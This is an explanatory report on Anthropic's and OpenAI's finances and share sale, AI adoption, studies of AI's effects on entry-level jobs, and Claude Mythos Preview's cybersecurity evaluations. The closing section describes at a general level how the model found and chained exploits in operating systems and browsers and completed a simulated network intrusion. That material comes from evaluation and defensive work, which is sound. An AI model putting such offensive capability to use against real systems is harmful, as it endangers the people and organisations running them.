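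Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and to $5.0 billion of computing rented on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under its long-term ones. It had underestimated demand and rented the missing computing at a premium. The loss doesn't fit what Amodei told Patel, which was that a company makes a profit when it underestimates demand and a loss when it overestimates it. Ordering too little cost Anthropic a few billion dollars, compared with the hundreds of billions at stake if Amodei had ordered too much.

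Anthropic still runs a smaller version of the risk he described. Usage-based sales made up 80% of its revenue in the first half, and many of those customers could leave at any time. Its suppliers are much safer. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report that an earlier draft of the prospectus listed $518 billion of computing commitments. Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of these commitments or had to pay for them regardless of how much computing it used.

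A rough stress test is to assume that revenue stops growing. At the third quarter's level, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year. It owes $70.7 billion, mostly for computing, in the year to September 2027, and its other cash costs are perhaps $22 billion a year, so it would fall short by about $25 billion. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Anthropic could comfortably survive one year without growth, but several would be much more dangerous because it has kept signing larger contracts.

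### The share sale

On 19 November Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Two days earlier, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had given a price range of $70 to $78 and a total of 825 million shares, so demand was stronger than the sellers had expected. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, reached the lower figure of $1.3 trillion from almost the same price, so must have counted fewer shares, probably leaving out those that Anthropic had promised but not yet issued.

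The next day the price was around $86. On 24 November it fell below the $83 sale price, as Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*. By 4 December it was about 45% above the sale price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Anthropic was worth nearly $2.2 trillion at that price, based on the Associated Press's count of shares.

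Investors raised their valuation of Anthropic by well over $600 billion in ten days. The technology didn't change that much in that time. Terrats (2026), in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, considers two such weeks the wrong basis for judging the sale, and they are an even worse basis for judging whether scaling works.

### OpenAI's sales and losses

OpenAI's accounts look considerably worse. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to leaked statements described in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It was spending more than two dollars for every dollar of sales. Anthropic's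 adjusted profit for the same quarter, which excludes stock-based pay and charitable charges, was 15% of revenue.

OpenAI's revenue run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune summarised. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". If the report is right, revenue was roughly flat while the company's technology improved, with new models and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, though two months is a short time.

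The two companies' revenue figures are hard to compare because they count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud company's marketplace and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic counts the full $100 as revenue and the $20 as a cost. A company that counts only what it receives would report $80 of revenue and the same profit, so Anthropic looks larger to investors who value companies by their sales. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

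This caused confusion in September, when news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's run-rate was $70 billion. Axios later explained, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026), that somebody had raised the figure to count partner sales in full, as Anthropic does. Anthropic is 70% larger than OpenAI on the published third-quarter figures. Scaling up OpenAI's $10 billion for that quarter in the same proportion as its run-rate gives $14 billion, which reduces Anthropic's lead to about 20%.

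### Money that goes round in a circle

Some of the money behind AI companies comes from their own suppliers. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker AMD agreed to invest $26 billion in Anthropic's share sale, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*, which cites CNBC. That is nearly a third of what the sale raised. Amazon and Google already owned stakes worth more than $100 billion each. Anthropic in turn buys very large amounts of computing from these companies.

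In such an arrangement, a chipmaker might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports higher sales, its share price rises, and it can afford to invest again. The deal may make sense for both companies, just as a car manufacturer can sensibly lend customers the money to buy its cars. But investors may mistake the sales for demand that would exist without the chipmaker's money. And if the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and the sales.

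In late November the Bank of England described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this made trouble in one place more likely to spread (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank said that share prices depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected. Its concern was debt, which makes a fall in prices more harmful because lenders who aren't repaid may have to cut back on lending to everybody else. It did not forecast that AI would stop improving.

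Circular deals account for little of Anthropic's revenue. The suppliers paid $26 billion for shares in the company, while its $33.2 billion of sales in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers, more than 1,900 of whom had spent at least $1 million over the previous year. OpenAI depends heavily on one partner, Microsoft, which owns a large stake in it and received close to half of the $34 billion OpenAI spent in 2025.

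### How strong the case for a bubble is

The best argument for a bubble is how much revenue Anthropic needs to justify its share price. PitchBook (2026) calculated that the company's private valuation of $965 billion in the spring made sense only if it had $345 to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and kept 40 to 50% of it after the direct costs of serving customers. Revenue would have to grow 50 to 60% a year from its third-quarter level to reach that range. The early December share price put Anthropic's value at more than twice the spring valuation. If the required revenue rises in proportion, Anthropic needs roughly $780 billion to $1 trillion in 2030, which means about doubling its sales every year until then.

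Amodei told Patel that he found it hard to see how the AI industry's revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030. He expects the industry to have three or four large companies, and Anthropic's share of the revenue might be close to what investors have already priced in. People who bought at $120 could therefore make only an ordinary return even if he is right about everything, and they could lose heavily if he is just two years too optimistic.

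There are early signs of the price competition that would hurt them most. Anthropic reported that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is only about 3.5% of the quarter's sales, and increased usage added many times that amount. The prospectus warned investors not to expect comparable growth to continue.

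The case against a bubble is that the demand is real and the computing is in use. In a typical investment mania, companies build capacity that goes unused. Anthropic had too little in 2026 and paid extra for more. By September, its customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much as they had then. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it raised from investors. With that much left, it doesn't need a rising share price to pay next year's bills.

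Both arguments can be right, since one is about the price and the other about the business. The evidence that the business is sound covers only about a year. It is good for Anthropic and much weaker for OpenAI, which needs outside money to cover its losses. Whether Anthropic's shares are worth $83 or $120 depends on profits in the 2030s, which nobody can estimate well.

For Amodei's claim about scaling, the more important comparison is between revenue growth and growth in computing costs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, almost 60% of its revenue, and Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing fourfold a year. If revenue kept growing 4.6-fold a year, as it did in the third quarter, it would just keep up. If revenue only doubled each year, which is about what the share price requires, compute would cost more than Anthropic's revenue within a year and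 more than twice its revenue within two. Anthropic would then have to slow its spending or keep asking investors for the difference, even if its shareholders were getting the growth they had paid for.

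## Trust, adoption and jobs

AI companies can keep paying for larger models only if customers quickly put the existing ones to work. Amodei told the Financial Times that AI can only "diffuse", or spread through firms and the economy, "at the speed of trust". The Decoder quotes him voicing public suspicion of the industry's promises ("Is that just propaganda?") and answering that companies "have to make it happen".

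### What holds customers back

Amodei was talking about the public's trust in AI companies, but the phrase applies at least as well to a firm's trust in a particular system. A hospital manager may believe Anthropic is honest and still doubt that Claude will copy every dose correctly. Other delays have little to do with either kind of trust. In February Amodei told Patel that a large company has to get legal approval for a new AI product, set it up for every employee, and satisfy its security and compliance departments. He said its leaders also have to decide that spending, say, $50 million makes sense, and then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using the product.

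A firm's trust in a system affects how much it gains from a better model. Suppose a report takes an employee 60 minutes to write, or 15 minutes to check if AI writes it. If the AI gets one report in ten wrong and the employee has to write those from scratch, the average is

15 + 0.1 × 60 = 21 minutes

A flawless model would bring this down only to 15 minutes. To save those 15 minutes too, the firm has to stop checking, which it will do only after checking many reports and finding nothing wrong. Much of the saving therefore takes months or years to arrive, even if the model improves overnight.

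In a March 2026 study, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory measured how far the use of language models lags behind their abilities. In theory, the models could speed up 94% of the tasks in computing and mathematics jobs. Claude covered 33% of the tasks, on a measure that gives full weight to those people hand over completely and half weight to those they do with its help. In other fields, the gap includes authorizing drug refills, which a model could speed up but which the researchers had not seen Claude do. They suggest that such gaps come from legal limits, special software, the need for a person to verify the result, and the models' own weaknesses. The study overstates the gap because it doesn't count tasks people do with ChatGPT.

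### "Diffusion is cope"

Patel told Amodei that diffusion was "cope", slang for a comforting excuse. He said people blame slow adoption when a model can't do a job. But firms hire people all the time and pay them more than $50 trillion in wages, and he argued that models as good as people should be much easier to bring in. An AI can read all of a company's messages and documents in minutes, and the company can avoid the risk of a bad hire by running copies of a model it has already vetted.

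Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code. Any developer can set it up easily, but individual developers and startups adopt such products many months before a large company that sells food. They all have access to the same model, so its limitations can't explain the delay. He expected AI to spread much faster than earlier technologies, "but not infinitely fast".

This is good evidence that large companies take some extra months. It doesn't explain why enthusiasts with no legal department, such as Patel, still hire people. He has tried for years to build AI tools for tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript. The models do "a seven-out-of-ten job", he said, and he can't coach them as he would an employee. Amodei conceded part of the point when he said models' unreliability at operating a computer was "actually blocking deployment".

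Patel's comparison leaves out the institutions that make it safe to hire strangers. An employer can check references and licences, and can dismiss or sue someone who does harm. Unlike one careless employee's mistakes, a flaw in a model also recurs in every copy, so the ease of copying that Patel counts as an advantage is a reason for firms to vet a model slowly.

Employers who believe in AI's capabilities may still not act on that belief. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, describe a randomized experiment in which employers saw evidence of how much white-collar work AI could automate. The employers had underestimated the amount and raised their estimates, but they didn't change their hiring plans. They expected higher productivity, new kinds of roles and more training instead.

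### Distrust among a billion users

In a long post on X on 15 August 2026, Amodei called the public's negative view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust". He wrote that people have for decades suspected companies and governments of finding new ways to cheat them, and that an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer would only look deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he added (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). As in the April interview, he admitted that AI companies had yet to deliver the benefits they promised.

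Two months earlier, in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had explained the public's worry differently. He rejected the idea that AI needs better marketing and attributed people's fear to risks they "correctly perceive" as real. Both explanations may be true, but they call for different responses. A cure for cancer would show that the industry keeps its promises, but it would do little to reassure someone who expects to lose her job.

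Many people use AI without trusting it. Around the start of 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About 66% used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least a fifth regularly used AI they weren't willing to trust. In 2026 Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 68% had asked AI for advice, as 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

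Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 about what they expected from AI, which is different from whether they trust it. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* calculates that the typical respondent's answers imply unemployment of around 5% in 2030. About one respondent in ten gave answers implying far greater upheaval.

Distrust has not visibly slowed the spread of chatbots. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026 (*DevDay 2026 Recap*), up from just over 800 million in October 2025 and 100 million in 2023. Use might have grown faster if people had trusted the companies more, but probably not much faster. Businesses have also bought AI quickly, as Anthropic's roughly twelvefold growth in a year shows.

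Letting an AI run the payroll requires a lot of trust, while asking a chatbot for a recipe requires very little because the user can ignore a bad answer. Amodei's phrase therefore describes uses like payroll much better than uses like recipes. Trust in an AI payroll system depends mainly on whether it works, and a cure for cancer wouldn't prove to a payroll manager that it does.

Public distrust may have more effect through politics. In his June essay, Amodei treats hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic anxieties. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day can still campaign against a nearby data centre. If enough people do, AI companies could run short of computing power even as demand for their products rises.

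### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He repeated the jobs forecast in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos and in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In it he also predicted AI as capable as all humans within two years. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei expected only half of the entry-level jobs to go because such AI would take a while to spread.

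Amodei sounded more hopeful in May 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", and each person becomes about ten times as productive. He was invoking the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

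Whether this saves jobs depends on how much more customers buy. Suppose 100 people at a law firm draft 1,000 contracts a month, and AI lets each person draft ten times as many. The firm still needs all 100 people if it can sell 10,000 contracts a month, but only 50 if it can sell 5,000. Amodei's hopeful remark and his original forecast can therefore describe the same technology with different levels of demand for its output.

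Amodei's emphasis has moved back and forth between hope and warning more than his view has. In February he told Patel that he expected demand for software engineers to fall by 90% at some point. In his June essay he saw a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss, and he argued in a footnote that AI might advance too quickly for the Jevons paradox to protect workers.

Amodei said that AI "could" do this, so no outcome would strictly refute him. As a prediction, the jobs claim would be correct if AI has left half as many entry-level office jobs as there would have been without it. The five years end in May 2030, or in January 2031 counting from his restatement. In August, Ma said the forecast was about 50% of white-collar jobs. He left out "entry-level", and without it the claim would be far larger.

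Unemployment of 10–20% doesn't follow from the loss of entry-level jobs alone. In Anthropic's economic model, 62% of American workers do knowledge work. If a fifth of those jobs are entry-level, half of them amounts to

0.62 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 6.2% of all jobs

US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. It would rise by 6.2 points, to about 10%, only if nobody who lost or missed out on such a job found other work. For it to reach 20%, AI would also have to displace a great many experienced workers.

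### Young workers in exposed jobs

The evidence closest to Amodei's forecast comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which three Stanford economists first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. The economists used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, all at firms that appear in the data throughout. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up and divided them into five groups.

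Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew about 10%. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, when keeping pace would have meant 110, and

89 / 110 = 0.81

which is a shortfall of 19%. By the same measure it was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose about 6%. The economists found that firms were mostly hiring fewer young people, not dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks. Where people use it mainly as an assistant, employment was flat or rising.

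A 19% shortfall doesn't mean that 19% of the jobs vanished, because the gap also grows when people change careers. If a graduate who would have become a programmer trains as an electrician, the exposed group loses a worker and the comparison group gains one. Both changes widen the gap. If it kept widening by four points every eleven months, it would be about 36% in May 2030, which would be a serious problem for young people but well short of half.

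*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) lists further weaknesses in its evidence. The gap shrinks when the economists compare occupations with similar levels of education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. Estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring still point the same way, but they have become more sensitive to the details of the method. The economists therefore describe the pattern without claiming that AI caused it.

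Other researchers disagree about how general the pattern is. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) notes that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger also found junior employment declining, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a British study in which firms with high AI exposure slowed hiring, especially for junior positions. But *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) lists two 2026 studies, by Fairlie and Wu and by the OECD, that found no distinct fall in junior hiring or no higher unemployment after language models arrived. In another study, vacancies in exposed occupations fell, but not significantly more for juniors than for senior staff.

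Anthropic's March study used the US government's monthly household survey to compare unemployment among workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations with unemployment among the 30% of workers whose jobs had no measured exposure. The gap between the two groups had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The method would probably have detected a rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment relative to the other group's, so a "Great Recession for white-collar workers" that doubled their unemployment from 3% to 6% would have shown up clearly. Massenkoff and McCrory did find that young people were starting jobs in exposed occupations about 14% less often than in 2022, though this result was only just statistically significant.

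In July McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported that newer data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among exposed workers. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. Lichtenberg presented this as a rebuttal of Amodei, whose deadline falls almost three years after McCrory's forecast ends.

Unemployment is also a poor measure of slower hiring of young people. If workers aged 22 to 25 held 8% of the jobs in an occupation, a 19% shortfall in their employment would equal only 1.5% of the occupation's jobs. Many of those affected would have found other work or stayed in education. Those still looking for a first job have no previous occupation, so the survey can't count them as unemployed programmers or accountants. McCrory's finding and the Stanford one can easily both be true.

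### Interest rates as a rival explanation

The main alternative explanation is that higher interest rates hurt the jobs exposed to AI. The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites Iscenko and Millet's findings that these jobs are concentrated in industries sensitive to interest rates, such as information and finance, and that vacancies for them began falling around the time rates started to rise.

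Frank and colleagues tested the timing with monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. The risk of claiming benefits began rising in exposed occupations in early 2022 and levelled off after ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT's release seemed to have a large effect in their statistical model, but that effect was no longer significant once they included interest rates.

They also examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onward entered AI-exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. These gaps also opened before ChatGPT's release. After the release, graduates whose courses covered more material that language models can handle found work faster and earned more in their first exposed jobs, which would be surprising if AI were making those skills worthless.

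This is strong evidence against blaming AI for the troubles of 2022 and 2023. It is weaker evidence about 2026, because the LinkedIn data on new jobs ended in December 2024 and the unemployment records in October 2025, before most of the past year's improvement in AI agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap they measured kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and that it persists when they control for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. They add that by November 2022 young workers in exposed jobs had only returned to roughly their position before the pandemic, so the later decline was more than the end of a hiring boom. Interest rates probably caused much of the early trouble, and AI is a plausible cause of some of what followed.

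### Layoffs attributed to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in a typical month, so companies blamed AI for roughly one job loss in 300.

The count depends on what executives choose to announce. Frank and colleagues describe "AI washing", in which a company blames AI for layoffs caused by poor sales, cost-cutting or excessive hiring during the pandemic. Shareholders are likely to prefer a story about new technology to one about bad management. A company may also cut staff to pay for AI it has yet to install, and sincerely give AI as the reason.

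The count can also be too low, because firms don't usually announce that they are hiring fewer graduates. If the Stanford economists are right that firms are adjusting mainly through hiring, most of AI's effect on young workers would not appear in a list of layoffs. The list also doesn't subtract jobs that AI creates. Goldman estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, though few laid-off customer service agents are likely to have moved into that work.

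### More code, slightly more software

Programming should show early whether AI makes people redundant or lets them produce more. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

The two figures fit together if writing code was only part of the work. Suppose it took up 36% of the effort behind a release, AI made it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else took as long as before. Output would then rise by a factor of

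1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) = 1.30

Even if AI wrote the code instantly, releases would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and get it approved. This limit protects programmers for as long as people have to do those other tasks. It also supports Patel, who asked Amodei in February where the "renaissance of software" was.

Downloads did not rise in line with the extra releases. That is a bad sign for the argument that the Jevons paradox will protect jobs, because it will do so only if customers want much more of what workers can now produce. But downloads are an imperfect measure of demand, since companies write a great deal of software for their own use.

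### Three scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 Anthropic's economists published a model of what AI might do to the American economy. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, divide workers into a knowledge group, whose tasks AI can take over, and everyone else. Displaced knowledge workers have to look for jobs in the other group, and unemployment rises because changing occupations is slow. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives several of the results for 2030:

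| Scenario | Tasks done with AI | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | +1.6% | little changed | 59% |
| Substantial | 12% | +8.3% | 4.6% | 56% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | +32% | nearly 12% | 45% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's range for unemployment. That scenario probably requires AI that improves itself and businesses that adopt AI quickly. In the substantial scenario, AI could do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of it without AI. As Anton Korinek pointed out in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), even an extraordinarily capable AI won't change the economy if people don't use it.

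The economists attach no probabilities to the three scenarios, which diverge almost entirely after 2027, so the low unemployment of late 2026 is compatible with any of them. Some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario better suited to a thought experiment. Anthropic has not resolved these objections. The model also leaves out recessions, including one in which laid-off workers spend less and cause further layoffs, so it may understate unemployment in the worst case.

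### Wage insurance, retention credits and income support

Amodei's June essay proposes ways to slow job losses and support people who lose their jobs. Anthropic (2026) gives the details in an accompanying policy framework, which groups its measures by unemployment rate: about 5%, about 10%, and above any previous peak.

Wage insurance belongs to the first level. If someone loses an $80,000 job and can find only one that pays $50,000, a scheme that covers half the difference would add $15,000 a year for a limited time. This encourages people to start again in a new occupation instead of holding out for their old salary. An American study by Hyman and colleagues found that wage insurance got people back to work and paid for itself, because the government saved on unemployment benefits and collected more tax. Studies of schemes in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Wage insurance also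 helps only people who can find another job, so it would be least useful in the future Amodei fears most.

Retention incentives are tax credits for companies that move workers into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. Economists have found that similar subsidies preserve jobs during a temporary shock but can keep unproductive firms in business. Governments would have to guard against fraud and paying companies to keep people they would have kept anyway. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its measures could make matters worse if the demand for labour fell permanently, because they tie income more closely to employment.

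At 10% unemployment, the framework relies mainly on longer unemployment benefits. Research on the Great Recession and the pandemic found that extended benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. At this level, Anthropic would also support rules to slow the displacement of workers, provided the rules applied to all firms, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others.

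If the losses were large and permanent, Amodei would turn to long-term income support, such as a universal basic income financed by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. The extreme scenario shows why he wants to tax capital. Total output there is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but workers' share falls from 60% to 45%, so for every $100 the economy would have produced, workers receive

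0.45 × $132 = $59

compared with $60 without AI. The whole gain goes to the owners of capital, whose part rises from $40 to about $73, and the United States taxes capital more lightly than labour. Without a change in the law, the government would collect a shrinking share of the economy's income just as more people needed help. Anthropic says it isn't ready to recommend particular policies for this case.

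The measures for today's conditions do the least for people entering the workforce, who seem to be the most affected. A graduate who can't find a first office job has no previous wage to insure, and a credit for retaining staff may lead firms to hire fewer newcomers. Anthropic proposes investment accounts for young adults but concedes that these grow too slowly to cushion near-term job losses. It also proposes monthly payments for new entrants who have searched for work without success, but only once unemployment has reached about 10%.

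## Claude Mythos and software vulnerabilities

When Amodei spoke to the Financial Times, the newest sign that models were still improving was Claude Mythos Preview's skill at breaking into software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic did not train the model specifically for this, and they attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. That supports Amodei's view that broad training produces abilities nobody set out to teach. It also means that a company can't easily improve a model's programming without making it more capable of hacking.

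### From flaw to attack

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets somebody do something its designers meant to prevent. An attacker first has to find one. If the developers don't know about the vulnerability, no patch exists, and security researchers call it a zero-day.

The attacker then needs an exploit, which is a program that uses the flaw to achieve a specific result, such as reading a password or running the attacker's own code. Many flaws are useless to attackers because some other protection blocks the attack.

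An attacker often needs more than one exploit. A browser runs each website in a sandbox, which separates it from the rest of the computer, so an attacker may need one flaw to get into the sandbox, another to get out and a third to take over the operating system. The chances of success at each step multiply, as they do for a test answer in which every token has to be right. A chain of four steps works about 6% of the time if each step works half the time, and about 66% of the time if each step works 90% of the time.

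Finally, the attacker has to strike before the target installs a patch. Publishing a patch starts a race, because attackers can use it to find the flaw. A large share of real harm comes from flaws that developers have already fixed, on systems where users have not installed the patch.

Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 found serious ones almost everywhere Anthropic looked, but it could rarely exploit them by itself. Given flaws in the part of Firefox that runs websites' programs, it wrote a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Both models attacked that part alone, without the browser's other defences. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits and combine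 them into complete attacks.

Mythos Preview also made it much faster to write attacks for known flaws, which leaves defenders less time to install patches. Anthropic gave it a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux operating system. The model chose 40 that looked usable and wrote successful attacks for more than half of those. One of the harder attacks took less than a day and cost less than $2,000, whereas a skilled researcher has usually needed days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit.

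### Thousands of flaws, few of them fixed

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old bug that would have let a remote attacker repeatedly crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search that found it took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other problems. Mythos Preview also found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a related system, without help after the first request. The flaw let anyone on the internet take complete control of certain servers. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find such flaws overnight and had a working exploit by morning.

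The model found many memory errors in the Linux kernel, some of which an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans produced no working remote attack because of Linux's layered defences. Its only successful attacks on Linux started from an ordinary user's account on the machine. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit.

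In April, outsiders could not check most of this. Anthropic counted thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws, but its claim about their severity was based on 198 reports that outside contractors had reviewed. The contractors gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89% of them and came within one level in 98%. Anthropic sent reports to the developers of the affected software only after a human check, so most of the findings had probably not reached anyone who could fix them. Developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the findings.

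Anthropic published hashes of its reports on flaws that were still unpatched. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and changing a single word of the document changes the code. When Anthropic later publishes a report that matches its hash, readers can be sure that the report existed in April, but they still have to judge whether the flaw was dangerous.

### Firefox

The best early evidence from outside Anthropic came from Mozilla, which makes Firefox and had to repair the flaws. Mozilla reported in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Two versions earlier, a search with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 fixes. Mozilla had improved its search tools in the meantime, so the difference isn't entirely due to the model.

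Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low, according to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

A high rating means that ordinary browsing could trigger the flaw, but the flaw alone may not let an attacker take over the browser. Mozilla bases the rating on the kind of crash a flaw causes and generally doesn't build exploits to test whether an attack would work. The 271 fixes are therefore strong evidence that Mythos Preview finds real mistakes, but much weaker evidence of how many attacks the fixes prevented.

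Mozilla's records also show that one of its defences worked. Researchers had previously escaped Firefox's sandbox in several similar ways, and Mozilla responded by redesigning the vulnerable part of the browser instead of fixing the escapes one by one. The models repeatedly tried the same kind of escape and failed. A well-designed barrier can evidently stop a whole class of attacks, even when a model tries them repeatedly.

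### The British government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on two kinds of exercise, described in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In the first, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

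The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16, and no earlier model had completed the whole attack.

With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But attackers can try repeatedly. An attacker with a 30% chance each time would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, provided nobody noticed the failures.

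That condition matters because the simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given a way in. The institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second simulation that involved industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never really got to the industrial part.

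Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that limit. OpenAI demonstrated this kind of run-time scaling with o1. The measured success rates therefore depend partly on the token limit, and an attacker who could pay for more tokens could get better results from the same model.

### The sceptics' case

Critics of Anthropic found that smaller models could identify some of the same flaws when someone pointed them at the right code. Some of Anthropic's own evidence supports the critics. Another company had used Opus 4.6, with human guidance, to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and other models found some of the bugs Mozilla fixed in April.

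Pointing a model at the right code, however, removes most of the work of finding a flaw. Suppose one of a program's 1,000 files contains a serious flaw, and a small model recognises it 90% of the time but also raises a false alarm on 10% of the other files. Searching the whole program would then produce about 100 false alarms and at most one real discovery, and someone would have to check them all. Mozilla had this problem with models such as GPT-4, whose false alarms made large searches impractical.

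Newer systems avoid it by testing each suspected flaw, which also worked for Mozilla with Opus 4.6. The critics are therefore largely right that finding flaws was not unique to Mythos Preview. Their case is weaker for exploits, where the results were 2 and 181. Epoch AI also distinguishes the two abilities and calls Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development.

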